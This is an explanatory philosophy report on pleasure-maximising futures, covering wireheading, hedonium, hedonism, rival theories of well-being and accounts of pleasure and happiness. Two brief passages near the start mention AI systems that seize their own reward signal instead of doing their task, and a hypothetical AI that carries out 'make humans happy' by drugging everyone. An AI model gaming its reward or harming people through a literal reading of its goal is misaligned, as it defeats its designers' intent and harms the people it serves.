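# Is a Future of Maximal Pleasure a Good Outcome?

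## What is a pleasure-maximising future?

A pleasure-maximising future is one that people, or machines acting for them, have arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where some hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. On their view, the best future is the one with the most pleasure, whoever feels it and whatever causes it. For most of the history of ethics, this view made little practical difference, since the obvious way to increase pleasure was to make ordinary lives healthier and freer. Electrodes, drugs, gene editing and the prospect of artificial minds may offer other ways, some of which lead to futures that many people find repellent.

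People who argue about whether a future of maximal pleasure is good often have different futures in mind. In one, which we can call mindless bliss, people lie with a drug line in the arm or an electrode in the brain and feel intense pleasure that never stops. They hardly think or remember, and they have no idea what is happening outside. Machines keep them fed and clean.

A pleasure-maximising future could be a solar system with no people in it, where machines have turned the planets into computing hardware that runs enormous numbers of minds that do nothing except feel good. Matter arranged solely to produce as much pleasure as possible is called hedonium.

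A high-baseline future would look far more familiar. People would still work, quarrel, bring up children and read novels, but their baseline, the level of mood that their feelings vary around and tend to return to, would be higher. An ordinary day might feel as good as the best day of the year does now.

An objection to one of these futures may not apply to another. The drugged people know nothing of the world, but people with a high baseline could follow the news as closely as anyone does today. The philosopher David Pearce has campaigned for a high-baseline future since the 1990s. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) complains that critics keep confusing it with soma, the pacifying drug in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, or with the laboratory rat that stimulates its own brain until it dies, and lately also with the AI system that learns to collect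 reward without doing its task. As an advocate, Pearce has an obvious interest in distinguishing his proposal from these cases, but the distinction is sound whether or not the proposal is.

### Wireheading, hedonium and gradients of bliss

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain rather than through anything in the person's life. It differs from mindless bliss in being a method rather than a condition, so somebody could in principle wirehead for ten minutes and then go to work. The American writer Larry Niven coined the term in a 1969 novella, *Death by Ecstasy*, in which a man is found dead in a locked Los Angeles apartment, having apparently starved while a device fed current to the pleasure centre of his brain. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, instead traces the term to experiments in which rats with implanted electrodes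 could press a button for stimulation, and some did so until they died of hunger or thirst. The two accounts are compatible, since James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect in 1953, long before Niven wrote. Pearce thinks the rats felt a compulsive urge with little enjoyment.

AI researchers have borrowed the word "wireheading" for a machine that gains access to its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum instead of doing what its designers wanted. AISafety.info also describes a powerful AI that is given a simple goal such as "make humans happy" and carries it out by pumping everyone full of heroin. Most people would regard that as a disaster, though the article concedes that some pure hedonists would not agree that anything of value had been lost.

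The word hedonium is more recent. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, introduced it in a short blog essay about how a utilitarian should estimate the value of the far future. He began from energy. The Sun's output is many orders of magnitude greater than the energy that goes into life on Earth, and only a fraction of the latter powers animal nervous systems. Very efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems far more cheaply, and designers could go further and strip a conscious program down to just the features that yield pleasure. Shulman called computing hardware optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware optimised for the most pain "dolorium". If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on either, then the galaxy's balance of pleasure over pain would come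 to roughly

*(H × energy spent on hedonium) − (D × energy spent on dolorium)*

where *H* is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and *D* the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Human and animal life does not appear in the formula because it would be too small to matter. Shulman's default guess was that *H* and *D* are equal. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a deadly injury costs an animal more offspring than one mating gains it, but a designer would be under no such pressure. All this takes for granted that software can be conscious, and nobody has built anything of the kind.

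Writers have since used "hedonium" more loosely. *Hedonium*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines it as an arrangement of the universe's resources optimised for pleasurable experience. The entry also lists a related term, "utilitronium", which some writers use as a synonym. Others use it for matter optimised for whatever turns out to have ultimate value, which might be satisfied preferences rather than pleasure.

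Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) describes a high-baseline future in which genetic engineering and nanotechnology abolish suffering in all sentient life, and "heritable gradients of bliss" replace pain in motivating creatures to act. The gradients matter because a person held at one fixed level of ecstasy would feel no worse with a hand on a hot stove than with a hand on a table. If feelings still rose and fell, but within a much higher range, touching the stove could feel less wonderful and the person would move their hand. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* contrasts his "information-sensitive" gradients with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss".

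So the high-baseline future does not, strictly speaking, maximise pleasure. It uses energy for gardens, conversations and the ability to notice dangers such as hot stoves, and that energy could have gone into hedonium. Someone who wants the greatest possible total pleasure has a reason to regard Pearce's world as a wasteful compromise, however happy its inhabitants are.

### Pleasure, well-being and hedonism

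Philosophers call an experience a pleasure if it feels good while someone is having it. Heathwood's *Hedonism*, an encyclopedia entry, lists falling in love, finding something out and helping a friend as well as bodily enjoyments such as chocolate and sex. Philosophers disagree about what such different experiences have in common. On the felt-quality theory, they share one distinctive feeling. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for that feeling in himself and could not find it. Many philosophers since have preferred an attitudinal theory, on which an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes or wants it.

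The dispute affects what a maximiser would have to build. If pleasure is a single feeling, an engineer might isolate it and produce it in bulk. If pleasure consists in liking an experience for its other qualities, each mind would need both an experience and the capacity to like it, so hedonium would have to be more complex than its name suggests.

Well-being is whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains it as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike things such as wealth, which are useful only as a means. Being good for someone also differs from simply being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting.

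Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain or displeasure is bad. It claims both that every pleasure is good in itself and that nothing else is, and a critic may attack either claim. A hedonist can still value friendship, health and honest work very highly as sources of pleasure, and can study hard for an exam for the sake of later pleasures. Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer who gave the theory its classic modern form, held that the value of a pleasure to the person who has it depends only on how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, the parlour game push-pin is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

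Hedonistic utilitarianism adds the rule that the right act or policy is the one that yields the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, with everyone's feelings counting equally. An egoist might accept the theory of value but reject this rule and pursue only his own pleasure. One can also keep the utilitarian aim of maximising the total but count other goods besides pleasure, as the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore did with knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, few philosophers now endorse hedonistic utilitarianism, and the hedonism puts philosophers off more than the utilitarianism does.

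J. J. C. Smart expressed these differences algebraically in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), where *x* stands for how pleasant a state of mind is, and *y* and *z* for its other good qualities. For John Stuart Mill, who thought intellectual pleasures better in kind than bodily ones, value behaves like *x* × *y* × *z*, so a state with no pleasure in it is worth nothing. For Moore it behaves more like (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*, so a state without pleasure can still be worth something. Bentham's version would be *x* alone. Smart called this a very rough analogy, and he was not thinking about hedonium. But if hedonium has an enormous *x* while *y* and *z* are zero, its value is enormous on Bentham's formula and zero on the other two.

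### What people seek

Hedonism about well-being is a claim about what is good for people, whereas psychological hedonism is the claim that every person ultimately desires only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Bentham asserted both together. He opens his best-known book by saying that mankind has "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which determine both what we ought to do and what we will do.

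The psychological claim faces serious counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1729 that people desire esteem and knowledge, and David Hume added hunger, vengeance and the wish for another person's happiness. None of these is a desire for one's own pleasure. A defender can answer that people want such things only because they expect pleasure from them. That answer is less plausible for a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. She may have done it for a brief moment of satisfaction, but nobody would think so without already being committed to the theory.

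Hedonism about well-being can be true even if people desire things other than pleasure for their own sake, because they might still benefit only from the pleasure they get. Nor would it follow if people desired only pleasure for its own sake. As Heathwood shows, that inference needs a further premise, that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for that person, and anyone who relies on this premise makes desire more fundamental than pleasure.

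### The two main rivals

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The thing they want must actually happen, but they need not feel satisfied or even know about it. A woman who wants to write a great novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one. A desire theorist's view of mindless bliss therefore depends on what the people in it want, and technology could change what they want. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. If a life's value is the sum of its satisfied desires, the drug makes the addict's life better every day. Many desire theorists avoid this conclusion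 by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to desires that a fully informed person would have.

Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people in themselves, commonly knowledge, friendship and achievement, and usually pleasure too. Mindless bliss and hedonium would provide a great deal of pleasure but very little of the other goods, while people in a high-baseline future could have plenty of them all. Critics find it high-handed to tell a contented hermit that he would be better off with friends he does not want. Some theorists reply with a hybrid view, on which friendship and knowledge benefit a person only if he enjoys or wants them.

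### Three questions to keep apart

Hedonists and their rivals disagree about whether such a future would be good for those in it, because they hold different views of well-being. The question also makes sense only if someone is there to benefit, which is clear enough for a man with an electrode in his brain but much less clear for a planet of hedonium.

Whether the future would be good overall is a separate question, because something can benefit a person without making the world better. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, compared two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe better. Someone persuaded by him could accept that only pleasure is good for a person and still deny that the best world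 is the one with the most pleasure. Benefit to people and overall value differ most in the case of hedonium. Making it would not improve the life of anyone now living, and might use up the matter they are made of, yet a hedonistic utilitarian would count the result as an immense gain.

Surveys and experiments can help show whether people would choose such a future. The best known use Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while cutting them off from the real world. But choices are uncertain evidence about value. A person might refuse a pleasure-giving electrode because she has children to look after or expects it to break, and neither reason bears on whether the pleasure would be good for her. Once the current is on, she might well refuse to have it switched off, but by then the device has altered the brain she uses to choose.

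## Why might the future with the most pleasure be the best one?

If people's choices are uncertain evidence of what is good, a defender of maximal pleasure needs other evidence. The American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette looks for it in experience. In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), she argues that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly, much as we observe colours. The Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer start from reason instead, asking which moral convictions are still credible once we know where they came from. All three arrive at hedonistic utilitarianism, which leads to hedonium in a few further steps.

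### Feeling that pleasure is good

Rawlette imagines a scientist taking an inventory of the qualities of conscious experience. The scientist has written down the colours, sounds and smells, and two qualities are left over. The only accurate way to describe one of them is "good", and the only accurate way to describe the other is "bad". If that is right, some facts about what an experience is like are also facts about value. The argument runs roughly like this:

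1. Pleasant experiences share a felt quality of goodness, and unpleasant ones a felt quality of badness.
2. To be good in itself just means to have the felt quality of goodness. Someone who had never felt anything good or bad would have no idea what ultimate value was.
3. So we know from feeling pleasure that it is good in itself, and nothing that lacks this quality is.
4. The quality gives everyone a reason to promote the experience, whoever has it.
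5. So the best state of affairs is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

Some patients on morphine say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. Rawlette takes this as a sign that badness is a distinct part of the experience and that the drug removes it. A sceptic might say that the drug removes only the urge to escape. Part of Rawlette's reply draws on the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel their hands and feet. The patients ignored the sensors' warnings that they were injuring themselves. When Brand's team made the warning painful, by delivering it to a part of the body that still had feeling, the patients switched it off. This shows that pain motivates people in a way that information does not. It is weaker evidence that badness is a quality of the feeling, since a sceptic can say that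 the patients just wanted the sensation to stop.

G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind because "Is pleasure good?" seems an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be bad on the whole because it ruins someone's health or reveals a vicious character. But a person who said that pleasant feelings were entirely bad in themselves would seem not to know what the words meant. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as the equal pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird, though the harm torturers do far outweighs it.

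Rawlette's fourth step extends the argument from her own pleasure to everyone's. Someone in agony feels that anybody who can help end it ought to, not just himself. Rawlette also follows Parfit in thinking that a person is just a web of connected experiences, beliefs and desires. If so, no deep fact makes my future pain more important for me to prevent than yours.

### The point of view of the universe

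De Lazari-Radek and Singer set out their case in a 2014 book that takes its title, *The Point of View of the Universe*, from Henry Sidgwick's phrase for the impartial standpoint. Their reasoning has this shape:

1. One individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another, and a rational being ought to aim at the good of all.
2. We should trust a moral intuition most if careful reflection finds it self-evident, other careful thinkers agree independently, and we cannot explain it as the product of some process that does not track the truth.
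3. Universal benevolence, the principle in the first step, passes this test. The conviction that we have special reason to favour ourselves and our families does not.
4. Only pleasure, in the sense of desirable consciousness, is good in itself.
5. So we ought to bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.

The third step relies on evolution. Natural selection would give people a bias towards themselves and their relatives, whether or not the bias was justified. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother, since two brothers or eight cousins would carry as many of his genes as he did. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) argue that natural selection would not produce concern for strangers who can offer nothing in return, so this concern is more likely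 to come from reason. They call the argument persuasive but not decisive.

Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, has long objected that egoism is as safe from evolutionary debunking as impartiality is. Evolution favours people who care for themselves and their kin, not pure egoists or people who are purely impartial. But in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) leans towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. The first group seems less rational to him. He thinks, however, that when equally competent philosophers disagree, each should suspend judgement.

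Evolution also explains our horror of pain, at least as well as it explains our love of our children. If such an explanation discredits a belief, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, on which hedonism depends. A hedonist could use Rawlette's answer and say that we know pain is bad by feeling it, however we came to have the feeling. So the argument from evolution seems to need something like the argument from experience.

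Even if it succeeds, the argument from evolution shows only whose good counts. Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that benevolence alone leaves open what is good. Their case for pleasure rests on reflection about what is ultimately desirable and on the faults of rival theories. Schultz, in a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, quotes their conclusion that hedonism is the most plausible alternative "if there is no satisfactory form of desire theory". Suikkanen (2014), in *Review of Katarzyna De Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's The point of view*, thought the book's defence of utilitarianism much stronger than its account of the nature of morality, with its defence of hedonism somewhere in between.

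Hedonists also need to explain why their view strikes so many people as wrong. De Lazari-Radek's *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* (2016), a Polish article on two objections to hedonism, offers several explanations. People who refuse to change places with a contented pig are probably imagining themselves rooting in the mud, which they would not enjoy. People who pity a fool for missing Mozart may be judging the fool by their own tastes. People may be reluctant to enter an experience machine partly because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever they already have. In one experiment, students who had been given coffee mugs wanted more than twice as much money to give them up as other students wanted when choosing between a mug and money.

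These explanations weaken the evidence against hedonism but don't add evidence for it. If we should distrust our intuitions about strange cases, we should also distrust the intuition that a galaxy full of bliss would be wonderful.

### Adding it up

Bentham listed seven measures of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same will follow), purity (the chance that the opposite will not) and extent, the number of people who feel it. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, notes that only intensity and duration belong to the feeling itself. Certainty and nearness matter to someone deciding what to do, but not to someone comparing two complete futures. Fecundity and purity drop out of that comparison as well, because the later pleasures and pains are already in the count. That leaves

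*value of a future = average intensity × duration × number of individuals*

with pain counting as negative intensity. Nothing in the formula marks a point at which there is enough. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept this even for dessert. If you prefer strawberry sorbet and knowingly choose toffee, and nobody else is affected, you have brought less good into the universe than you could have, and they consider that wrong, though not very wrong.

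Suppose a teacher could live 80 years at an average of +3 on a pleasure scale, for a total of 240. She could instead spend those years on a drug that keeps her at +10, for a total of 800, but she would have no pupils, no children and little idea of where she was. A hedonist must say the second life is better for her, leaving aside other people's feelings. The 240 already includes the pleasure she would get from her pupils and children, and on this view they add nothing else to her good.

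A pluralist, who thinks that other things besides pleasure are good in themselves, can object that she loses knowledge, love and achievement. But if he counts pleasure at the same rate and adds the other goods to it, he can refuse the drug only if he values those goods, apart from the pleasure they gave her, at more than 560. With a better drug, at +100, the second life is worth 8,000, and he would have to value them at more than 7,760.

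He could multiply pleasure by awareness instead of adding, as in Smart's formula for Mill. That protects his view less than it appears to, because enormous pleasure multiplied by a little awareness is still a very large number.

Duration can have the same effect as intensity. Crisp imagines a soul who may choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If Haydn averages +5 a year, his life totals 385. An oyster at +0.01 a year passes that total after 38,500 years.

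More people can likewise make up for less pleasure per person. A life of 80 years at +0.1 is worth 8, so 101 people whose lives are barely worth living outweigh one person whose life is worth 800. Parfit called the large-scale version of this result the "repugnant conclusion". Schultz says that de Lazari-Radek and Singer still judge outcomes by total pleasure and doubt the intuition against this conclusion, arguing that we hardly register the difference between 100 million and 10 billion intuitively.

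The future with the most total pleasure need not contain the most intense pleasure. Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who doubts that such totals make sense, observes that a designer could concentrate units of pleasure in a single ecstatic mind or spread them across many mildly contented ones. A utilitarian would choose whichever gave the larger total.

### From happier people to hedonium

If only the total amount of pleasure counts, it does not matter what kind of mind feels it. A civilisation with a limited supply of energy would therefore get the best result by using it for whatever yields the most pleasure per joule. That is unlikely to be human beings, who also use energy for digestion, movement and memory.

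Giving simulated people company might also waste computing power. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares this to the online game World of Warcraft, whose servers slow down when many players gather in one place because every player's actions have to reach all the others. If a thousand simulated people knew one another, each would need a mental model of the other 999, while a thousand solitary Robinson Crusoes would need to represent only trees and rocks. The same computing power might support so many more Crusoes that total happiness would be higher, even if each were a little less happy.

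The step to hedonium also requires that pleasure in new minds count as much as pleasure in existing ones. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels defends a premise of this kind, that the pleasure a possible person would feel is a reason to create her. Someone who thinks we should make existing people happy, but have no reason to create new happy people, can accept the earlier steps of the argument and still have no reason to build hedonium.

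The value of a future with hedonium also depends on whether a given amount of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman guesses that it can, because both seem to need the same machinery. If feeling something requires links to reflection, memory and decision-making, pain requires them as much as pleasure does. If he is right, a future with moderately more hedonium than dolorium would be enormously good, and he suggests that even quite weak benevolence could bring it about.

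In the comments on the essay, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman repeated that a designer need not copy evolution's arrangements. Another commenter worried that if a powerful group wanted hedonium, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to produce dolorium, so the two might tend to appear together.

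The Center for Reducing Suffering gives another reason to doubt the symmetry. If our main drive is to be rid of needs and discomforts, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, and so no pleasure to match the worst agony. If Shulman's guess is far off, his galaxy could be a terrible outcome instead of a very good one.

### Would anyone be left?

The essay on the EA Forum mainly argues that maximizing pleasure could mean replacing happy lives with isolated moments of pleasure. Utilitarians who write about the far future usually describe it as full of happy lives, and for now, the way to get more pleasure is to improve somebody's life. Later, it may take fewer resources to simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal, and run that moment in a loop without the years that led up to it. Or the most pleasure per unit of computation might come from simulating a butterfly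 sipping nectar from a marigold, copied an astronomical number of times. Such a future might contain no one like us, and according to the essay, it would be far worse than one full of happy lives.

A hedonist might reply that such cases are impossible, because pleasure requires consciousness and consciousness requires something like a life, with memories and plans. The essay compares this to defending economic output as the ultimate goal by insisting that output always comes with welfare. Someone who would give up that goal if output could grow without welfare already cares about something else.

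A hedonist who commented on the essay guesses that a mind's capacity for good experience grows faster than the computing power that goes into it. If so, the best use of the galaxy would be a network of vast, growing minds with experiences much richer than ours, and the butterflies would be a poor use of computing power. He may be right, but nobody knows how pleasure scales with computation. He adds that he is uncertain enough about ethics to think for a long time before converting the universe into anything, but his caution does not answer the objection to his theory.

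The most consistent reply is to accept replacement. A hedonist can say that we recoil from the butterflies because we are attached to creatures like ourselves, as evolution would lead us to be. The loss of human pleasures is real but small compared with the gain. And if Rawlette is right about persons, a human life is only a series of connected experiences, so replacing it with better experiences destroys nothing of a different and higher kind.

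The two sides disagree about whether people matter because pleasure occurs in them, or pleasure matters because it is good for people. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who also commented on the essay, takes the second view. Someone who agrees with him can believe that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go better and still mourn the people hedonium replaced.

### One scale for every pleasure?

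All the sums so far depend on pleasures having sizes. If pleasures share no distinctive feeling, as Sidgwick concluded, it is unclear what those sizes would measure. Moen answers that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, as loudness is for sounds. A pneumatic drill can be louder than a violin even though the two sound nothing alike. The pleasantness of a single activity can also change as it continues. The first four slices of bread are a pleasure, the next two are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and anything past the seventh hurts.

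This is a good answer to the complaint that pleasures are too varied to compare, but it does not yet justify arithmetic. To say that 800 exceeds 240 by 560, we need equal units and a true zero as well as a ranking from less pleasant to more. In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Nelson (2020) makes it an explicit part of his theory that pleasures have magnitudes, that these depend only on intensity and duration, and that we could in principle express them in such numbers.

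Knutsson doubts that anyone has explained what the numbers would measure. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride, and suggests that the question has no clear meaning until someone defines a unit of each. A common proposal defines a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a person can notice. But a machine built to register as many tiny differences as possible might score highly on this measure without feeling anything very good.

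Pain makes the problem harder. Sidgwick treated pain as negative pleasure, on the same scale. Singer and de Lazari-Radek used to agree, but after reading the philosopher Adam Shriver, who argues that the brain handles pleasure and pain very differently, they are no longer sure they can defend the single scale.

Rachels argues that, even within hedonism, outcomes can't be ranked by adding up their pleasure and pain. He claims that "hedonically better than" is not transitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Sums can't produce such a ranking, because if A's total is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. For example, a year of agony seems better than a century of slightly milder pain, which seems better than a still longer stretch of even milder pain. If the series continues, it ends in a faint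 ache that lasts for aeons, yet many people would choose that ache over the year of agony.

This problem matters more for some comparisons than for others. If the drugged teacher feels better at every moment than she would have felt in the classroom, a hedonist can prefer the drug without using units of pleasure. But units are necessary for trading off intensity, duration and numbers, for calculating the pluralist's 560, and for weighing hedonium against dolorium. These are the calculations that favor something other than human lives.

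### From "good" to "the only good"

Pummer (2017) notes that most pluralists agree with hedonists that pleasure is good for people in itself, and disagree only over whether anything else is. Feeling that pleasure is good cannot settle whether other things are good too, just as tasting sugar cannot settle whether other things are sweet.

Rawlette closes the gap by defining "good in itself" as having a certain felt quality, so that nothing unfelt can be good in itself. But her own test of coherence counts against this definition. "Pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way" does sound like a misuse of words, but "It is good in itself to know the truth, even when it brings no pleasure" sounds like an ordinary opinion that anyone can understand, though it might be false. She can say that people who hold this opinion are confusing what is good in itself with what is useful, and some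 of them probably are. But that would make them mistaken about value, whereas her definition implies that they are contradicting themselves.

Nelson appeals to simplicity instead. A theory with one good is simpler than a theory with five, and other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler theory. He admits that simplicity can only break a tie, so hedonists must first show that their theory is as plausible as its rivals on every other count, including what it implies about the teacher and the drug.

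## How does pleasure differ from happiness?

The teacher on the drug feels more than three times as much pleasure as she would have in the classroom, yet many people would hesitate to call her happy. If they are right, the future with the most pleasure may not be the happiest, and someone who wants people to be happy has no reason yet to prefer it. Whether they are right depends on what pleasure and happiness are, and philosophers disagree about both.

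### What makes an experience pleasant

A sensation can stay much the same while the enjoyment disappears, which is one reason to explain pleasure by the person's attitude rather than by a feeling that all pleasures share, as the felt-quality theory does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, the pleasantness of a taste varies with how well nourished the eater is, and the same touch can delight or distress someone depending on how they feel about the person touching them. The felt-quality theory could still be true, because pleasantness could be a further feeling that only sometimes accompanies the taste. Either way, an engineer could not produce pleasure just by reproducing the taste.

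Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is pleasant because the person having it wants it. He refines this idea through a series of cases. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting, as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting is no pleasure. So the person must want the sensation for its own sake. A man who loved a sugary cereal as a child may long to taste it again and then find it far too sweet, so wanting it beforehand is not enough. And someone might wish she could smell roses while she is smelling them without realising it, so her desire must be for the very sensation she is having. That leaves the following definition:

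*A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.*

Heathwood uses "wants" to mean that the person favours the sensation, or gives it a mental "thumbs up". This kind of wanting differs from an urge to get something, which the brain produces through a system partly separate from the one that produces enjoyment.

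Heathwood's theory explains why pleasure and displeasure are opposites. If they were simply two feelings, their opposition would be puzzling, since middle C on a piano, for example, is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo. On his theory, they are opposites because wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it. But most people would say they want a massage because it feels good, whereas Heathwood says it feels good because, while it lasts, they want it. He admits that his explanation is less intuitive but thinks the theory's advantages outweigh this.

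The American philosopher Fred Feldman explains pleasant sensations through a different attitude, taking pleasure in a state of affairs. A baseball fan can be pleased that her team has won without having any pleasant sensation. On Feldman's theory, a sensation is pleasant if the person takes this kind of pleasure in having it. Against the desire theory, he imagines a scientist who makes himself dizzy for research until he comes to want dizziness for its own sake, even though it may still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that anyone who really favours a feeling for its own sake must like it. People who doubt this may be projecting their own dislike of dizziness onto the scientist.

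Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, criticises both attitude theories and defends the older idea that pleasure is a feeling. One of his objections is that Feldman's theory allows for pleasure without any feeling.

The theories differ on drugs whose effects a person does not welcome. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug without asking, and the patient feels a warm glow spread through her body. On the felt-quality theory, the glow is a pleasure if it has the right feel, whatever she thinks of it. Someone maximising pleasure could therefore count it as a gain even if she demanded an antidote.

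On Heathwood's theory, whether the glow is a pleasure depends on what she objects to. If she dislikes the glow itself, it is an unpleasant sensation. If she objects only because the drug stops her from thinking, or because nobody asked her, she may still favour the glow for its own sake, in which case it is a pleasure that she has other reasons to refuse. Feldman can say that she is pleased to be feeling the glow and displeased that the nurse drugged her, and that both attitudes count towards her balance of pleasure over displeasure.

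A drug that produced both the glow and a liking for it would give her pleasure on all three theories, including the attitude theories, and a designer who wanted as much pleasure as possible would make the drug that way. But she could feel this pleasure without taking pleasure in anything else in her life. Pallies (2025) points out in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* that if solar flares somehow caused him to feel pleasure, it would not follow that he took pleasure in solar flares. For that, he would need a pleasant experience that represented a solar flare. Similarly, a drug could make a mother feel wonderful without giving her any pleasure in her children.

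### Three accounts of happiness

Some writers use "happiness" for a life that goes well, and others use it for a state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), confusing the two leads to merely verbal disputes, like objecting to an economist's work on banks because it leaves out rivers. In this report, the word means the state of mind, since the other sense is the same as well-being. In this sense, a scholar can believe that only fools are happy, and pity them for it, without contradicting herself.

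On the hedonistic account, people's happiness over a period depends on how they feel at each moment, whatever they remember later. Hedonists have traditionally counted people as happy if their pleasure exceeds their displeasure by any amount. Some psychologists have proposed that flourishing requires more than three times as much positive feeling as negative, but the evidence for any particular ratio is highly controversial.

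On the life-satisfaction account, people are happy if they have a favourable attitude to their life as a whole. This allows for priorities other than feeling good. An artist who suffers a great deal may still wholeheartedly endorse her life because of her work. But if she is depressed, it seems odd to call her happy. It is also unclear how much we can learn from a person's verdict on their life. A person could reasonably rate the same life a four out of ten or a seven, and could reasonably be content with a two or insist on a nine. They might be satisfied with their life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being wrong either time.

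Daniel Haybron, a philosopher at Saint Louis University, has developed the emotional-state account, on which happiness is roughly the opposite of anxiety and depression. It includes joy, but also absorption in what one is doing, vitality, calm and confidence. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022), Haybron argues that happiness also includes a readiness to feel such things, which he calls mood propensity.

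Haybron explains the difference with an imaginary robot that guards a warehouse. When the robot finds a cockroach, it deals with it and carries on. When it detects a burglar, it goes on high alert, treats small anomalies as threats and stays that way for some time after the police have left. If there have been many break-ins lately, it also becomes more sensitive, so it takes less to put it on high alert. In people, the response to the cockroach corresponds to a passing pleasure or displeasure, high alert to a mood or emotion, and the change in sensitivity to a change in mood propensity. Haybron counts moods, emotions and mood propensity as parts of happiness, but gives passing pleasures at most a minor role. Someone with an anxiety disorder may feel relaxed after a massage, but Haybron calls such happiness fragile because very little would make her anxious again.

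The choice of account of happiness affects who counts as happy. Haybron cites a time-use study in which unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, though their experiences were about as pleasant overall. They enjoyed any given activity less but spent more of their time on enjoyable ones. Haybron plausibly infers that their emotional condition was worse, though the study did not measure it directly. He also notes that in most studies, life satisfaction fell little or not at all after the COVID-19 pandemic began, while symptoms of anxiety and depression rose steeply. In a worldwide sample described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, household income correlated more strongly with how people rated their lives (0.44) than with positive feelings (0.17).

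### Haybron's argument against the hedonistic account

Haybron has argued against the hedonistic account since *Happiness and pleasure* (2001). With the additions he made later, the argument runs as follows:

1. If happiness is a surplus of pleasure over displeasure, every pleasure makes a person at least slightly happier while it lasts.
2. Many pleasures do not. A person can enjoy eating a cracker, or even have an orgasm, without being any happier.
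3. Some of what makes a person happy or unhappy is neither pleasure nor displeasure. A depressed man who is enjoying a joke is still depressed, because he is prone to slide back.
4. So being happy is a condition a person is in, which includes how they are disposed to respond to things. A pleasure is an event.
5. The hedonistic account therefore mistakes a condition for a series of events, and no adjustment to how we count the events will fix it.

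Haybron compares happiness to the condition of a car. An engine that knocks because of bad fuel may be in excellent condition, while one that tends to knock is in worse condition even when it is running quietly.

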